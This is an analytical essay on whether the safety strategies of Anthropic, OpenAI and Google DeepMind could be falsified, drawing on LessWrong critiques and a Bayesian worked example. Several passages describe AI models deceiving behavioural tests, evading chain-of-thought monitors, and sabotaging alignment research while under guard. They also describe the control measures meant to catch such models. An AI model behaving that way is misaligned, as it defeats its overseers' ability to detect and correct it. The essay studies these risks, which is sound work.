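# Do OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety strategies face the same unfalsifiability objection as Anthropic's?

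## The objection to Anthropic's strategy and how to test a strategy for it

The unfalsifiability objection is that an AI company has worded its safety strategy so that no evidence could show it wrong or require the company to change course. Critics have pressed it hardest against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic published a plan in 2023 that covers futures in which AI safety turns out to be easy, hard or impossible. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have their own strategies. All three companies build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and warn that later models could do catastrophic harm.

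A developer that warns about the dangers of AI has to explain why it builds AI anyway. Much of the explanation is that nobody knows how difficult alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, will be, so a careful company prepares for several possibilities at once. Critics suspect that this argument can become an unconstraining hedge, an expression of uncertainty that leaves every course of action open, especially continuing to build.

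### The three scenarios

The dispute goes back to *Core views on AI safety*, an essay that Anthropic posted on 8 March 2023. In it, Anthropic writes that no one knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that even the near future of the technology is hard to predict. The company therefore declines to bet on one view of the problem. It places the difficulty of building safe advanced AI on a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and divides the spectrum into three groups of scenarios.

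In the optimistic scenarios, methods that existed in 2023 largely suffice. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. The main remaining dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic's safety work would then matter less, and the company might turn to helping policymakers.

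In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic expects its research to matter most in these scenarios, where its task would be to find safe ways of training powerful systems and get others to adopt them.

In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic concludes that in that case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The company would collect evidence that safety techniques fail and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. In a "near-pessimistic" case, it might instead focus on safety research while AI progress halts.

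Anthropic gives no probabilities for the three groups in its essay. It does give one estimate about the future, a more than 10 percent chance that broadly human-level AI arrives within a decade, but that estimate is about the speed of progress, not how hard safety is.

Instead of giving probabilities, Anthropic promises to always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not", because signs of such a scenario may be sudden and hard to spot. Taken literally, this is a strong commitment because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to call the situation safe, but Anthropic does not define sufficient evidence.

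Anthropic also admits that the most pessimistic worlds may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which complicates the promise. It returns to this point when discussing mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations into something a person can follow. If its other research goes well, Anthropic expects to produce models that appear aligned even under very hard tests, including tests that deliberately tempt a model to misbehave. That result would fit a very optimistic world and one of the worst worlds equally well, because a deceptive model would also pass the tests. Anthropic says that telling these cases apart is "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

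The essay argues for building frontier models because some serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic also expects that if future large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models will produce compelling evidence of the danger. So even in the pessimistic case, the plan includes building them until someone has that evidence. The company said it would soon publish commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and these became its Responsible Scaling Policy.

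### What the critics charge

A colleague cross-posted the essay to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate in public, and readers immediately asked how likely the company thought each scenario was. An Anthropic researcher in the thread declined to give an official distribution, but wrote that the staff's views averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", with little evidence so far to move them from it. The researcher added that a chance of about 33 percent for the pessimistic case would be terrifying, and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that case. The researcher also said that the company's research was currently focused more on the easier worlds because effort there was most effective, and that work that raised the odds of a good outcome from, say, 20 to 30 percent was within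 reach.

One commenter replied that the portfolio hides a conflict, because what makes sense if alignment is easy often works against what makes sense if it is hard. Scaling up quickly, for example, is fine if alignment comes almost by default but very risky if deception appears abruptly in a larger model. As evidence that abrupt change is possible, the commenter pointed to research in which models went from almost no success at three-digit addition to 80 percent after a slight increase in size. The commenter argued that a prudent developer who expected such surprises would pause scaling and work out how new abilities had emerged between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4.

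The commenter's next point comes closest to the unfalsifiability objection. On an uncharitable reading, the commenter wrote, a uniform prior gives Anthropic "enough free parameters and wiggle room" to conclude that scaling is good whatever anyone says against it, because "you can always make recourse to a different expected world". The word "unfalsifiable" is a summary of what this commenter and the critics below say, and none of them uses it.

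The same commenter claimed that Anthropic would keep scaling even in the pessimistic scenario so that it could sound the alarm. That reading of the essay goes too far, since Anthropic writes that nobody should develop very advanced systems in such a world. But the commenter is partly right, because the prohibition depends on a state of the world that no one can observe directly. Anthropic says what it would do in each scenario but very little about what it would do after a given test result. It does name the failure of its own safety techniques as a key sign that the problem is insoluble, but it doesn't say how much failure, or what kind, would count.

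Others in the thread raised problems that better wording would not fix. One commenter argued that if many developers estimate the difficulty of alignment and each makes some error, those who underestimate it will think building is worthwhile, so one company's balanced view does not make the industry cautious. Another doubted that a warning would come, because complex systems often drift into failure without a clear sign. This commenter argued that a run of good results therefore proves little, and that a developer should have to explain in theory why its safety mechanism will keep working.

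In 2024 the LessWrong user aysja returned to Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, in which it is an empirical fact that people cannot control such systems. The user asked, "And in what worlds do we learn this empirical fact without catastrophic outcomes?" An alarm is also useful only if someone can act on it. Governments seldom restrict companies over harm that has not yet happened, and Anthropic was then lobbying to remove pre-harm enforcement from SB 1047, a Californian AI bill. In aysja's view, the alarm made up about a third of Anthropic's safety plan, and the lobbying weakened it. The user concluded that Anthropic's plans for this scenario were not real ones, at least not in the "beliefs-pay-rent" sense, a reference to the forum's maxim that a belief should tell its holder what to expect. Elsewhere aysja argued that any laboratory that governs its own safety should be able to state exactly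 what would make it stop, and that none had done so.

An earlier complaint was about trust. Andy Matuschak wrote in a note titled *Anthropic*, last updated in April 2023, that the essay did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of which push towards going faster. Matuschak quoted a comment by "Oliver at Lightcone", who feared that the plan amounted to "we are the good guys" and relied on the character of the company's leaders. The two complaints are compatible but distinct, because a plan can have definite content and still depend wholly on who carries it out.

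Some recent critics think the strategy has definite content. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers a specific plan from the company's conduct: race to the most capable AI that Anthropic believes it can control, pause to use its lead over competitors for alignment research, then finish and gamble on a single decisive act. CA23 thinks this will go wrong, partly because the lead looks likely to be less than a month. A plan that can fail in such a specific way is not vacuous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the company is well suited to difficult problems that its methods can handle, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond the range of those methods. On both accounts, Anthropic has in effect bet on the intermediate scenarios. If so, the three-scenario language misleads by making that bet look like a neutral position.

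Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject on 30 November 2026. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as believing that people can build AI safely and adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike much of the 2023 essay, this sentence gives a condition for stopping. However, the condition is a change in the company's own belief, and the sentence does not specify which observations would cause that change.

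### Theories that nothing could refute and policies that nothing would change

The word "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it rules out some possible observation. A theory that fits every outcome can't be used to predict which one will happen. His stock example of a theory that fails this test was Alfred Adler's psychology, which Popper thought could explain any human action, and its opposite, by feelings of inferiority.

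Anthropic's essay has this fault only in part. Its statement that safety may be anything from very easy to impossible rules nothing out, but the statement is hardly a theory, and Anthropic presents it as a description of what it does not know. The essay also makes claims that could turn out false, such as that some safety methods work only on large models.

The critics' complaint is mostly about conduct, and a policy can be unresponsive to evidence even when the beliefs behind it are testable. A commuter who checks the forecast every morning but drives to work in all weather will know by noon whether the forecast was wrong, but it has no effect on how she travels. Conversely, someone may hold an untestable belief and still follow a strict rule about when to stop. Popper's criterion of falsifiability therefore does not settle whether a safety strategy binds the company that wrote it.

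To test a strategy, it helps to treat it as a rule that determines which actions a company may take given the evidence it has. The strategy constrains building only if the company could obtain evidence on which the rule would not allow it to keep building. Otherwise, the strategy may still guide research and hiring, but it doesn't limit the activity that worries the critics.

Four questions follow from this definition.

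1. Does the strategy forbid some action? If nothing ever leaves the list, the remaining questions do not arise. Degrees matter here, since a rule that can delay a product launch is weaker than one that can end a training run.
2. Does it name the trigger in advance? A company that decides after a test what the test meant can always decide that it meant "continue".
3. Can anyone see the trigger in time? A condition that becomes visible only through a catastrophe, or only once the dangerous system exists, is not attainable in the sense that matters.
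4. Does the rule hold when its author wants to waive it? An action that the company can put back on the list at will was never really off it.

The critics had already asked most of these questions in different words. The second matches aysja's demand for red lines, and the third matches aysja's question about catastrophe. For the fourth, aysja invoked the "LeCun test", which is whether the rules would still work if someone who thought the danger unreal had to apply them. The test is named after Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such dangers.

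Anthropic's 2023 essay does well on the first question because it rules out building very advanced AI in the pessimistic case. It fails the second because it doesn't define "sufficient evidence". On the third, the best argument against Anthropic is its own concession that the worst worlds may look like the best ones until late. On the fourth, the essay states only an intention to let an independent organisation evaluate Anthropic's models and their safety.

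### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a company can have a rule for stopping, run honest tests, and never meet the rule's condition. Suppose the company gives the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. It decides to stop if the probability of the pessimistic case reaches 0.30. Two tests are available, and each gives either a clean result or a failure.

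| Case | Probability before testing | Chance that Test A is clean | Chance that Test B is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Pessimistic | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each case is its prior probability times the chance of the observed result in that case, divided by the sum of these products over all three cases.

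A clean result on Test A has probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.865. The pessimistic case contributes 0.18 of this, so its new probability is 0.18 / 0.865, or about 0.21. A failure has probability 0.135. The pessimistic case contributes 0.02 of this, so its new probability is about 0.15. Both figures are below 0.30, so the developer knows before it runs the test that it will carry on.

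A failure on Test A makes the developer less worried about the pessimistic case, because failures are most common in the intermediate case, where models have visible flaws. In the pessimistic case the model nearly always behaves well. Test A represents the kind of behavioural test that Anthropic warned about. More clean results do not help much either, because even if the developer repeats the test and every run is independent and clean, the probability of the pessimistic case never rises above about 0.23.

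In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but still considered alignment hard and unsolved. These views are consistent if good behaviour today is weak evidence about much stronger systems, but then that behaviour cannot settle whether to go on.

Test B separates the cases. A clean result has a total probability of 0.285 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.605, and it lowers the probability of the pessimistic case to 0.02 / 0.605, or about 0.03. A failure has a total probability of 0.395 and raises the probability of the pessimistic case to 0.18 / 0.395, or about 0.46, which is well above 0.30, so a failure halts the work. An interpretability method that could reliably detect a model's deception would be such a test.

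The threshold matters as much as the test. If the developer had promised to halt at 0.50, it could have continued after a failure on Test B, though the promise would have sounded nearly the same. But a rule that does make the developer halt will sometimes do so unnecessarily. In this example, Test B fails about 40 percent of the time, and in slightly more than half of those failures the world is not the pessimistic one, so the developer would have stopped for a problem it could have solved. That prospect will tempt any company to explain a failure away, which is why the fourth question is separate.

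On one strict reading, Anthropic's promise to act as though the pessimistic case might hold reverses the rule, so that the developer may build only after evidence has pushed the probability of the pessimistic case below some low figure, say 0.05. With the same numbers as before, a clean result on Test B would permit building, but neither result on Test A would. So a weak test never stops building under a "build unless" rule but always stops it under a "halt until" rule. Anthropic kept building after March 2023. Perhaps it had better evidence than Test A, would accept a higher figure than 0.05, or meant something looser by the promise. The essay doesn't give readers a way to tell which.

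### When hedging is reasonable

Preparing for several futures can still be reasonable, and planners in many fields do it deliberately. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends it for AI governance, arguing that neither expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions. The paper also describes methods for judging a strategy by how it performs across several plausible futures.

There is also a mathematical argument for spreading research across scenarios. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* models a planner who faces 100 possible scenarios and divides effort among them according to their estimated probabilities, each raised to some power. A power of zero spreads effort evenly, and higher powers concentrate it on the scenarios that look likeliest. When the estimates are random guesses, the even spread is best, because it avoids regret and has a higher expected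 value than concentrating on a few scenarios. The result weakens if each scenario needs a minimum of effort before the work is useful, because the planner then has to leave some out. Still, a company whose staff average out near a uniform prior has good reason to spread its research widely. A defender of Anthropic in the LessWrong thread argued roughly this, saying that the portfolio seemed reasonable given real uncertainty about which scenario holds, and that those who rejected it were mostly more confident of the pessimistic case.

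The argument works for research effort because effort can be divided. Ten people can study interpretability while ten others study oversight, without getting in each other's way. But training a stronger model is a single act with consequences in every scenario, and the commenter who attacked the portfolio thought those consequences good in some and terrible in others. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* addresses a similar problem. Several interventions may each plausibly do harm on someone's view, yet combining them can be robustly better than doing nothing, because one makes up for the damage another might do. Anthropic could likewise argue that its frontier models may speed up a dangerous race, but that its safety research and its readiness to raise the alarm more than compensate. That would be a legitimate argument, but it would need estimates of how large the harm and the compensation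 are, and the 2023 essay has none.

People at the company can name such figures when pressed. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* describes a conversation between its author and Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic about the chance that aligning superintelligent AI would require a pause of ten years or more. They agreed that a 15 percent chance would be a crux, meaning that their disagreement about strategy depended on it. Hatfield-Dodds put the chance nearer 5 percent, and the author conceded that at 5 percent the right course would be unclear. Their uncertainty had consequences for strategy, since both could say which number mattered and which side of it they were on. But this was a conversation, and no company policy depended on the answer.

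A hedge is empty only if every result leads to the same action. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a hedge that passes this test. It argues that people should work as hard as they can for a global pause in AI development and prepare a fallback in case they fail. In the fallback, the companies that take alignment seriously stop together shortly before superintelligence and use their joint lead for alignment research until a less careful rival is about to overtake them. The odds of either plan are open to dispute. But whether governments have agreed on a pause is public knowledge, and the size of a lead is too, though less precisely. A company that followed this advice would have to act differently depending on both.

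## The case that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make claims that could prove wrong

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety plans on a forecast of how AI will develop, whereas Anthropic's 2023 essay starts from a range of possible scenarios. The forecast's central part is the continuity claim, that AI progress comes in steps small enough for lessons from one system to carry over to the next. If this claim is false, much of the two companies' safety work loses its justification. A defender can therefore argue that they have taken a position on how AI will develop, which Anthropic declined to do.

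### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from March 2025, that it has changed its mind about how the world will get to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. It used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expects the first AGI to be one step in a gradual series of increasingly useful systems.

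OpenAI derives opposite policies from these two pictures. If progress is discontinuous, developers can learn little from today's models about the one that matters, and can only practise by treating weak systems with far more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. This is the argument for iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successively stronger models and learning about safety from their use. It adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt, and writes that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also recalls that people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as either a setback or a chance to learn, depending on which picture they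 held.

OpenAI then lists five principles. "Embracing uncertainty" means treating safety as an experimental science rather than relying on theory alone. "Defense in depth" means stacking safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. "Methods that scale" are safety methods that work better as models become more capable. "Human control" means people can supervise AI systems and shut them down, within bounds that society sets. "Community effort" covers shared research, funding for outsiders and voluntary commitments.

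Most of these are maxims, which are neither true nor false, but the third contains a prediction. OpenAI believes it can use growing machine intelligence to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It says this is "not yet proven" and that evidence from stronger systems could change its approach.

One method of this kind is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls it the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked, and describes the idea behind it as "appealingly scalable". But OpenAI's evaluations indicate that the method has become less reliable as models have improved, the reverse of what the third principle asks for. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that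 OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything out. This is good evidence for the defence, because OpenAI made a bet that could go wrong, measured the method's reliability and published an unfavourable result.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan in much more detail. The plan addresses severe harm, defined as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. A developer cannot wait to observe such harm before acting, so it has to prepare with little evidence. Shah and colleagues state five assumptions they used to decide what to prepare for.

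| Assumption | What the plan draws from it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues: developers improve AI through more computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms | Choose safeguards that fit today's training methods | Progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, or a different kind of AI takes over |
| AI has no ceiling at human level | Use AI to help oversee AI, because people alone will not be able to | Abilities level off at the best human performance despite further scaling |
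| Timelines are uncertain, and very capable AI by 2030 is plausible | Prefer safeguards that a developer can put in place at any time | Strong evidence of a barrier that rules out 2030 |
| Progress may accelerate as AI automates research | Speed up safety research with AI too | Evidence that improvements in AI software yield ever smaller further improvements |
| Progress is approximately continuous | Test safeguards on each generation and leave the most distant capabilities for later | A large, general jump in ability after a modest increase in inputs |

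Shah and colleagues name two objections that would "falsify" the first assumption. They don't explicitly list what would refute the others. Those entries in the last column follow from how they define each assumption.

The first assumption is fairly testable. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" argues for it over about five years, up to 2030, and gives examples of what would violate it, such as AI that makes little use of learning, or emulations of human minds. It notes that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. It also cites a study that found that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030.

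For the second, they point to tasks on which machines have already surpassed people. The best chess program they cite is rated 3643, against a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected win rate of 98.8 percent. They found no principled argument that progress in other fields should stop at the human level.

The third assumption looks most like Anthropic's hedge, because it would hold whether very capable AI arrived in 2029 or still didn't exist in 2031. But it does affect the plan, because a company that might have only five years cannot rely on research that needs twenty.

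For the fourth, Shah and colleagues borrow a model from the economics of growth. If A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into it, then

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where θ is a constant, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ reflects how much additional effort helps. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c. Effort then rises with efficiency, so that I = cA, and the equation becomes

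dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

Growth is faster than exponential if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. For example, if β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about an eighth less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about an eighth more when r is 0.83.

The 0.83 estimate comes from computer chess, the field with the best data, and its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. The median estimates for four other fields are above 1, but the differences are not statistically significant. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes acceleration look too likely, but it also holds the total stock of computing power fixed, which has the opposite effect. Better data could count against the assumption, but the data would have to be strong, because Shah and colleagues claim only that acceleration is plausible.

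### What counts as a jump

Continuity carries the most weight of the five, because it is the authors' reason for not preparing for arbitrarily capable AI. They define it relative to inputs, namely computation, data and research effort, and make no claim about progress per month or year. They also allow for surprises within three limits:

- A jump must not be too large. A model should not go from complete inability at a task to reliable success in a single step.
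- Jumps must not be too frequent. A developer should be able to deal with the few that happen at reasonable expense.
- A jump must not be too general. It should affect a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

These limits would allow for the sudden gain in three-digit addition that a LessWrong commenter cited against Anthropic's portfolio, because that surprise was confined to one kind of sum. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for such gains and found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and another was GPT-4 on a test whose designers had chosen it because language models did badly on it. Both gains came after training computation increased roughly tenfold or more.

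Broad measures of ability change more smoothly. One study they cite predicted scores on large collections of tasks to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in computation. That supports the claim that general ability does not go suddenly from nothing to mastery, but an error of 20 points could matter a great deal to a developer deciding when to have a safeguard ready.

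The authors also concede that although some apparent jumps disappear under a smoother measure, researchers may find that measure only after seeing the jump, and the abrupt measure is often the one that matters in practice. They add that users might discover how to get much more out of a model already on the market, which would make untested abilities available to everyone at once.

The definition narrows what could refute the claim. Automated research counts as an input, so AI could go from assisting researchers to far surpassing them within months without breaking continuity, if the amount of automated research had grown to match. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" compared with the previous three years. That forecast is consistent with Google DeepMind's version of continuity, but it is harder to tell whether it fits OpenAI's,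 because the March 2025 statement does not define a continuous step.

Still, a developer can at least roughly measure the inputs. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every working day of human labour. With figures like this for successive models, an outsider could begin to check whether abilities had grown out of proportion to effort.

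### Two lines of defence and the risks left for later

Shah and colleagues focus on misuse, which Google DeepMind handles through its Frontier Safety Framework, and on misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment.

The first is to train a model that has the intended goals. Since people will struggle to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, the plan relies on amplified oversight, where AI helps them judge it. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to help a person evaluate them. The developer trains the model on the resulting judgements and searches for situations where it still misbehaves, so that training can cover those too.

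The second line of defense is designed on the assumption that the first has failed. The developer treats the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and recording what it does. A monitor that costs little to run reads the model's output and passes suspicious cases to a more capable and more expensive one.

Both lines of defence have tests they could fail. In an alignment stress test, a team tries to show that an assumption in the plan is false. In a control evaluation, testers train or prompt the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe and check whether the safeguards stop it.

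A control evaluation partly avoids the problem Anthropic raised in 2023, that a deceptive model and an aligned one may look the same. The testers themselves devise the attack a malicious model might attempt, so they can learn something about the pessimistic case without knowing whether they are in it. But the result is only as good as that attack, and a model more capable than its testers might find one they missed.

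Shah and colleagues want results of this kind to support safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest safety case is that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought this argument suited the models of 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying. They were still far from certifying a model by understanding its inner workings.

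They also admit that the second line of defense cannot do everything the first can. In the long term, they hope each aligned generation of AI will align the next. But a misaligned model under guard would not try its best at this and could sabotage research that people find hard to check.

The plan excludes honest mistakes because its authors expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from them unlikely. It also excludes structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, because these often call for new norms or institutions. It defers goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it learns and reasons during use, along with risks from AI that edits its own weights and the new dangers of superintelligence.

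Deferring a risk this way amounts to predicting that signs of it will appear in time. For goal drift, the paper names how well a system can learn to learn as the ability to watch. For superintelligence, it says that nobody yet knows which new capabilities would matter. The case for waiting assumes continuity, so if that assumption failed, the safeguards would be inadequate and the developer would have postponed the wrong problems.

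Google DeepMind has not replaced the plan. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the 2025 paper "remains the best place to read our overarching vision", but they also describe two changes to the team's work. The team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, after mainly negative results on practical tasks. It also began working on the everyday alignment of Gemini, Google's main AI model. It had avoided this partly because current problems seemed a poor guide to future ones, but it now thinks current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will substantially accelerate AI research. These decisions show that evidence and argument can change what Google DeepMind's safety researchers do, although neither decision was about whether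 to build the next model.

Shah, who leads the team, has also taken a position on the question Anthropic left open. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Shah disputed the common view that AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it, and said there is no particularly compelling argument that this is the default outcome. The plan does not depend on Shah being right, because its second line of defence assumes the model is misaligned.

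### Handing alignment research to AI

OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research has been running long enough that some of its promises can be checked against what happened. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the company wrote that nobody had a solution to alignment that would work for arbitrarily capable systems, and that finding one would probably be very difficult. It aimed instead to build an AI system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people can.

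The plan rested on premises that could be false. OpenAI believed that developers could probably align such a system well enough without fundamentally new ideas. It also believed that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, and that a relatively narrow system would be sufficient and easier to align than a general one. The company said the plan could fail if a major discontinuity made most lessons from current models useless, or if the least capable model that could help with alignment research was already too dangerous to use.

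An essay from December 2022, *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, divides the plan into six steps and argues that failure at any of them would probably lead to catastrophe:

1. OpenAI builds a model that can help with alignment research.
2. It uses the model mainly for that purpose and slows its other research when necessary.
3. It finds a way to evaluate the model's proposals.
4. It finds a way to decide when scaling up to a stronger assistant is acceptable.
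5. It uses a powerful aligned system to end the period of acute danger.
6. It works out what future humanity wants and how AI can help bring it about.

The essay rates OpenAI's account of the first step as adequate, the second as inadequate and the third as unclear, and finds no account of the last three. At the fourth step, the company would have to decide whether to build something more powerful. OpenAI had thus made testable claims about what its models would be able to do, but had not said what evidence it would need before going further.

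*Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced an OpenAI team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It would develop a training method, check the resulting model for problems, and test the process by deliberately training misaligned models to see if its techniques caught them. OpenAI dedicated 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort. OpenAI's standard for success included evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

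The company disbanded the team in less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

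According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. Without that explanation, the number did not make the promise testable. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. On the last reading, nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet its four-year deadline, but it now works towards other dates. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman set the goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

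On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, so this does not contradict the announcement, but it shows how much OpenAI's claim to have reached the goal depends on the definition.

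The deadline OpenAI set in 2023 was for solving a safety problem, whereas its goals for 2026 and 2028 are to build more capable research systems. OpenAI hopes these systems will also work on alignment, but it could meet both goals without solving alignment. In the same announcement, the company wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors.

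### What the companies must do if a claim fails

Both companies, then, make claims that evidence could refute. Whether those claims constrain the companies depends on whether their strategies forbid some action and specify the trigger in advance, which are the first two of the four questions.

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will continue, and they name the developments that would prove this wrong and say what would follow. If progress stalls, they expect their approach to "fail relatively gracefully", because much of the danger would recede as well. If a new paradigm takes over, "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach". That commits Google DeepMind's safety researchers to writing a new plan, but they do not say that the company would hold back the new kind of AI in the meantime. On continuity, they write that if progress became completely unpredictable,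 adequate protection would be economically infeasible, but they do not conclude that a developer should then stop training stronger models.

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment comes closer to being falsifiable. If the company decided that progress was discontinuous after all, it would have reason, by its own argument, to return to the caution it showed with GPT-2. But OpenAI describes that caution as a past approach and does not promise to return to it. For models whose risks become unacceptable, it mentions options such as testing them in secure settings or limiting access to trusted users. The Superalignment announcement was even vaguer about failure. OpenAI hoped that, if it lacked very high confidence in its solutions, its findings would let it and others "plan appropriately".

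In September 2026, OpenAI committed to responding to unacceptable safety risks with measures that include slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. This partly answers the first question but not the second, because the company itself judges what is unacceptable. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe differently has the same gap. OpenAI had paused some training that summer because of a security incident involving its own agents, not because one of its published forecasts had failed.

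Anthropic's 2023 essay does better on the first question than either company's strategy statement, because it rules out building very advanced AI in the pessimistic case. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make more of their beliefs testable, but neither commits to stopping if the claims that are easiest to test prove wrong. OpenAI promises to stop in some cases, but it names no result that would require it to. Both companies leave it to their safety frameworks to specify which test results trigger which obligations.

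## The case that these strategies allow building whatever happens

Neither company's strategy statement names a result that would make the company stop building, and critics of both have concluded that the companies will continue regardless of what they find. Some of these critics think the companies' claims are too vague to test, while others think the claims are clear enough but false.

### What changed between Altman's draft and the published essay

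OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, on 24 February 2023, less than two weeks before Anthropic posted its three scenarios. Altman (2023) wrote that AGI might arrive soon or in the distant future, and that progress from the first AGI to much stronger systems might be slow or fast. He did not predict which, but wrote that many at OpenAI thought it would be safest if AGI arrived soon and progress after that was slow. Meanwhile, the company would pursue iterative deployment.

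Altman had sent a draft to several outsiders for comment, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Soares later published his comments alongside the draft and the final wording, leaving out some draft passages at Altman's request. Two of the exchanges bear on whether the essay commits OpenAI to anything.

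| Subject | Altman's draft | Soares's comment | Published essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gradual release achieves | It helps to "avoid" a situation in which developers have one chance to get AGI right | Releasing weak systems does not help with the one-chance problems Soares expects | It helps to "minimize" such situations |
| What happens if the harms of release come to outweigh the benefits | "we would significantly change our plans" | This is too vague to understand fully, and Altman should spell it out | "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" |

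"Avoid" was the riskier word because a single one-chance situation would have proved it wrong. A company that promises to minimise such situations can run into one and still say there would otherwise have been more. In the other passage, Altman clarified which plans would change, but not when or what would replace them. The added words also narrowed the promise, because a company that stopped releasing models could still train them.

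Soares thought Altman had cut and reworded sentences so that they allowed for more views of the future, sometimes including Soares's own, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own judgement. Altman also deleted a sentence about OpenAI's 2022 plan for alignment research. Soares had commented that the idea basically wouldn't work unless the early systems were already very well aligned. The published essay keeps the idea, saying that OpenAI will eventually use AI to find better alignment techniques.

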